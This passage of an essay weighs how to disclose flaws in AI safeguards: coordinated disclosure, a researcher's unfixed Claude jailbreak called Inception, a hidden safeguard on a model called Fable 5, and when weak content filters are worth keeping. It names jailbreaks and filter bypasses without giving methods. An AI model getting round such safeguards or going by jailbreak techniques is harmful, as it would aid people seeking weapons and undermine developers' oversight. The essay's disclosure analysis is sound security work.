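The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, takes this approach in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. For serious flaws it considers fixable, including universal jailbreaks, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It decides case by case about problems such as flattery and manipulation, which may have no specific fix. It may withhold details that would help someone make a weapon, especially when a model's weights are public and nobody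 can repair the copies. Transluce may also give no advance notice to developers with a record of retaliating against researchers.

*ADVERSA* (2026) withheld the exact prompts that had worked against three companies' models, but did not privately warn any of the companies before publication, on the grounds that the general techniques were already well known.

Carlini thinks the delay before publishing an attack should depend on whether anyone can fix the flaw. A website's owner can repair it for every visitor at once, so waiting protects people, but nobody can repair a picture an artist has already posted. He and his colleagues therefore sent Glaze's developers a draft to check for errors but did not wait for a new version before publishing their attack. Each day's delay would have let more artists post work they wrongly believed was safe.

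He also describes a flaw that he kept to himself for four years. As a student at Berkeley, he found a way to change other students' enrolment records, and could have made people drop out of the university by sending them an email. He said nothing because the system's builders had left long ago and nobody could fix it. No other university was going to adopt the system. The news wouldn't have helped the students, who couldn't stop using it, whereas artists who heard about the attack on Glaze could at least stop posting. For a flaw that nobody can fix soon, the better test seems to be whether the people at risk can protect themselves once they know.

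Coordinated disclosure also depends on the developer fixing the flaw. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint from a researcher who had reported two jailbreaks of Claude. Anthropic marked them "resolved", but the researcher says that one of them, called Inception, still worked with the same prompts shortly before the company's stock-market listing. One of the two techniques in the CERT notice is also called Inception. If it is the same one, it had been public for about a year and a half by then.

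A private report can also have large public consequences. After Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached the White House, according to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the filters, foreign adversaries could too. If any reported bypass could get a product pulled from the market, companies would have a reason to discourage people from looking for bypasses.

### What secrecy buys

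The owner of a weak safeguard may prefer to keep its design secret. Hall and colleagues accept that this helps, since attackers first have to work out the design. But they warn against making secrecy the main protection, citing Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals the system. Secrecy also keeps away outsiders who might have found and reported the safeguard's flaws.

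Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5 shows how briefly secrecy can last. The company estimated that it would have affected about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said that hiding the safeguard let it release the model sooner and target requests more narrowly. The company used secrecy in place of robustness, but the model's own documentation revealed that the safeguard existed, and Anthropic soon apologised for hiding it.

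The secrecy was also a problem for honest users. A researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 could not tell whether the safeguard had caused it. Secrecy is easier to justify for a few weeks while a developer repairs a reported flaw, because the repair will replace it.

### A shop's filter and a weapons filter

Schulhoff would tell the furniture chain not to worry about jailbreaks. A customer who gets its assistant to discuss chemical weapons could have asked the underlying model the same questions directly, and only the model's developer can do much about that. Van hamme, in *Jailbreaking*, adds that serious attackers can download capable models with the safeguards already removed. The filter therefore protects little besides the chain's reputation and computing bill.

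Under those conditions, the case for keeping the filter is sound if the filter is cheap and seldom turns customers away. Even Schulhoff sees some use for very narrow filters, such as one that stops an assistant from discussing competitors. The case weakens once the chain lets the assistant issue refunds. The chain should then limit refunds in ordinary software, for example by capping each one at the price of the order, so that the loss stays small when someone gets past the filter.

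The same premises support a different conclusion when the safeguard is an AI developer's filter for weapons questions. Almost all users are still harmless, but a single malicious one could kill thousands of people. If protection should match the value of what it protects, the developer should pay for a much stronger filter and accept that it will sometimes refuse a chemist with a legitimate question.

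A weak weapons filter may still be better than none on a model already in use, since some amateurs will give up at the first refusal. How much it helps depends on what people can get elsewhere. Van hamme thought jailbreaks revealed little that wasn't already in textbooks or search engines, but expected the danger to grow with the models' abilities. The developer should not treat such a filter as a reason to release the next, more capable model.

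The developer also has the most to gain from an attack by a friendly researcher, because it can update a hosted model for everyone at once. A researcher who breaks the filter should report the method to the developer privately. They should also publish how long the attack took and how widely it worked, but not the method or the model's answers, so that customers and governments can judge how far to trust the filter. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't recall the copies, and publishing the method would mostly help attackers, even after a 60-day delay.
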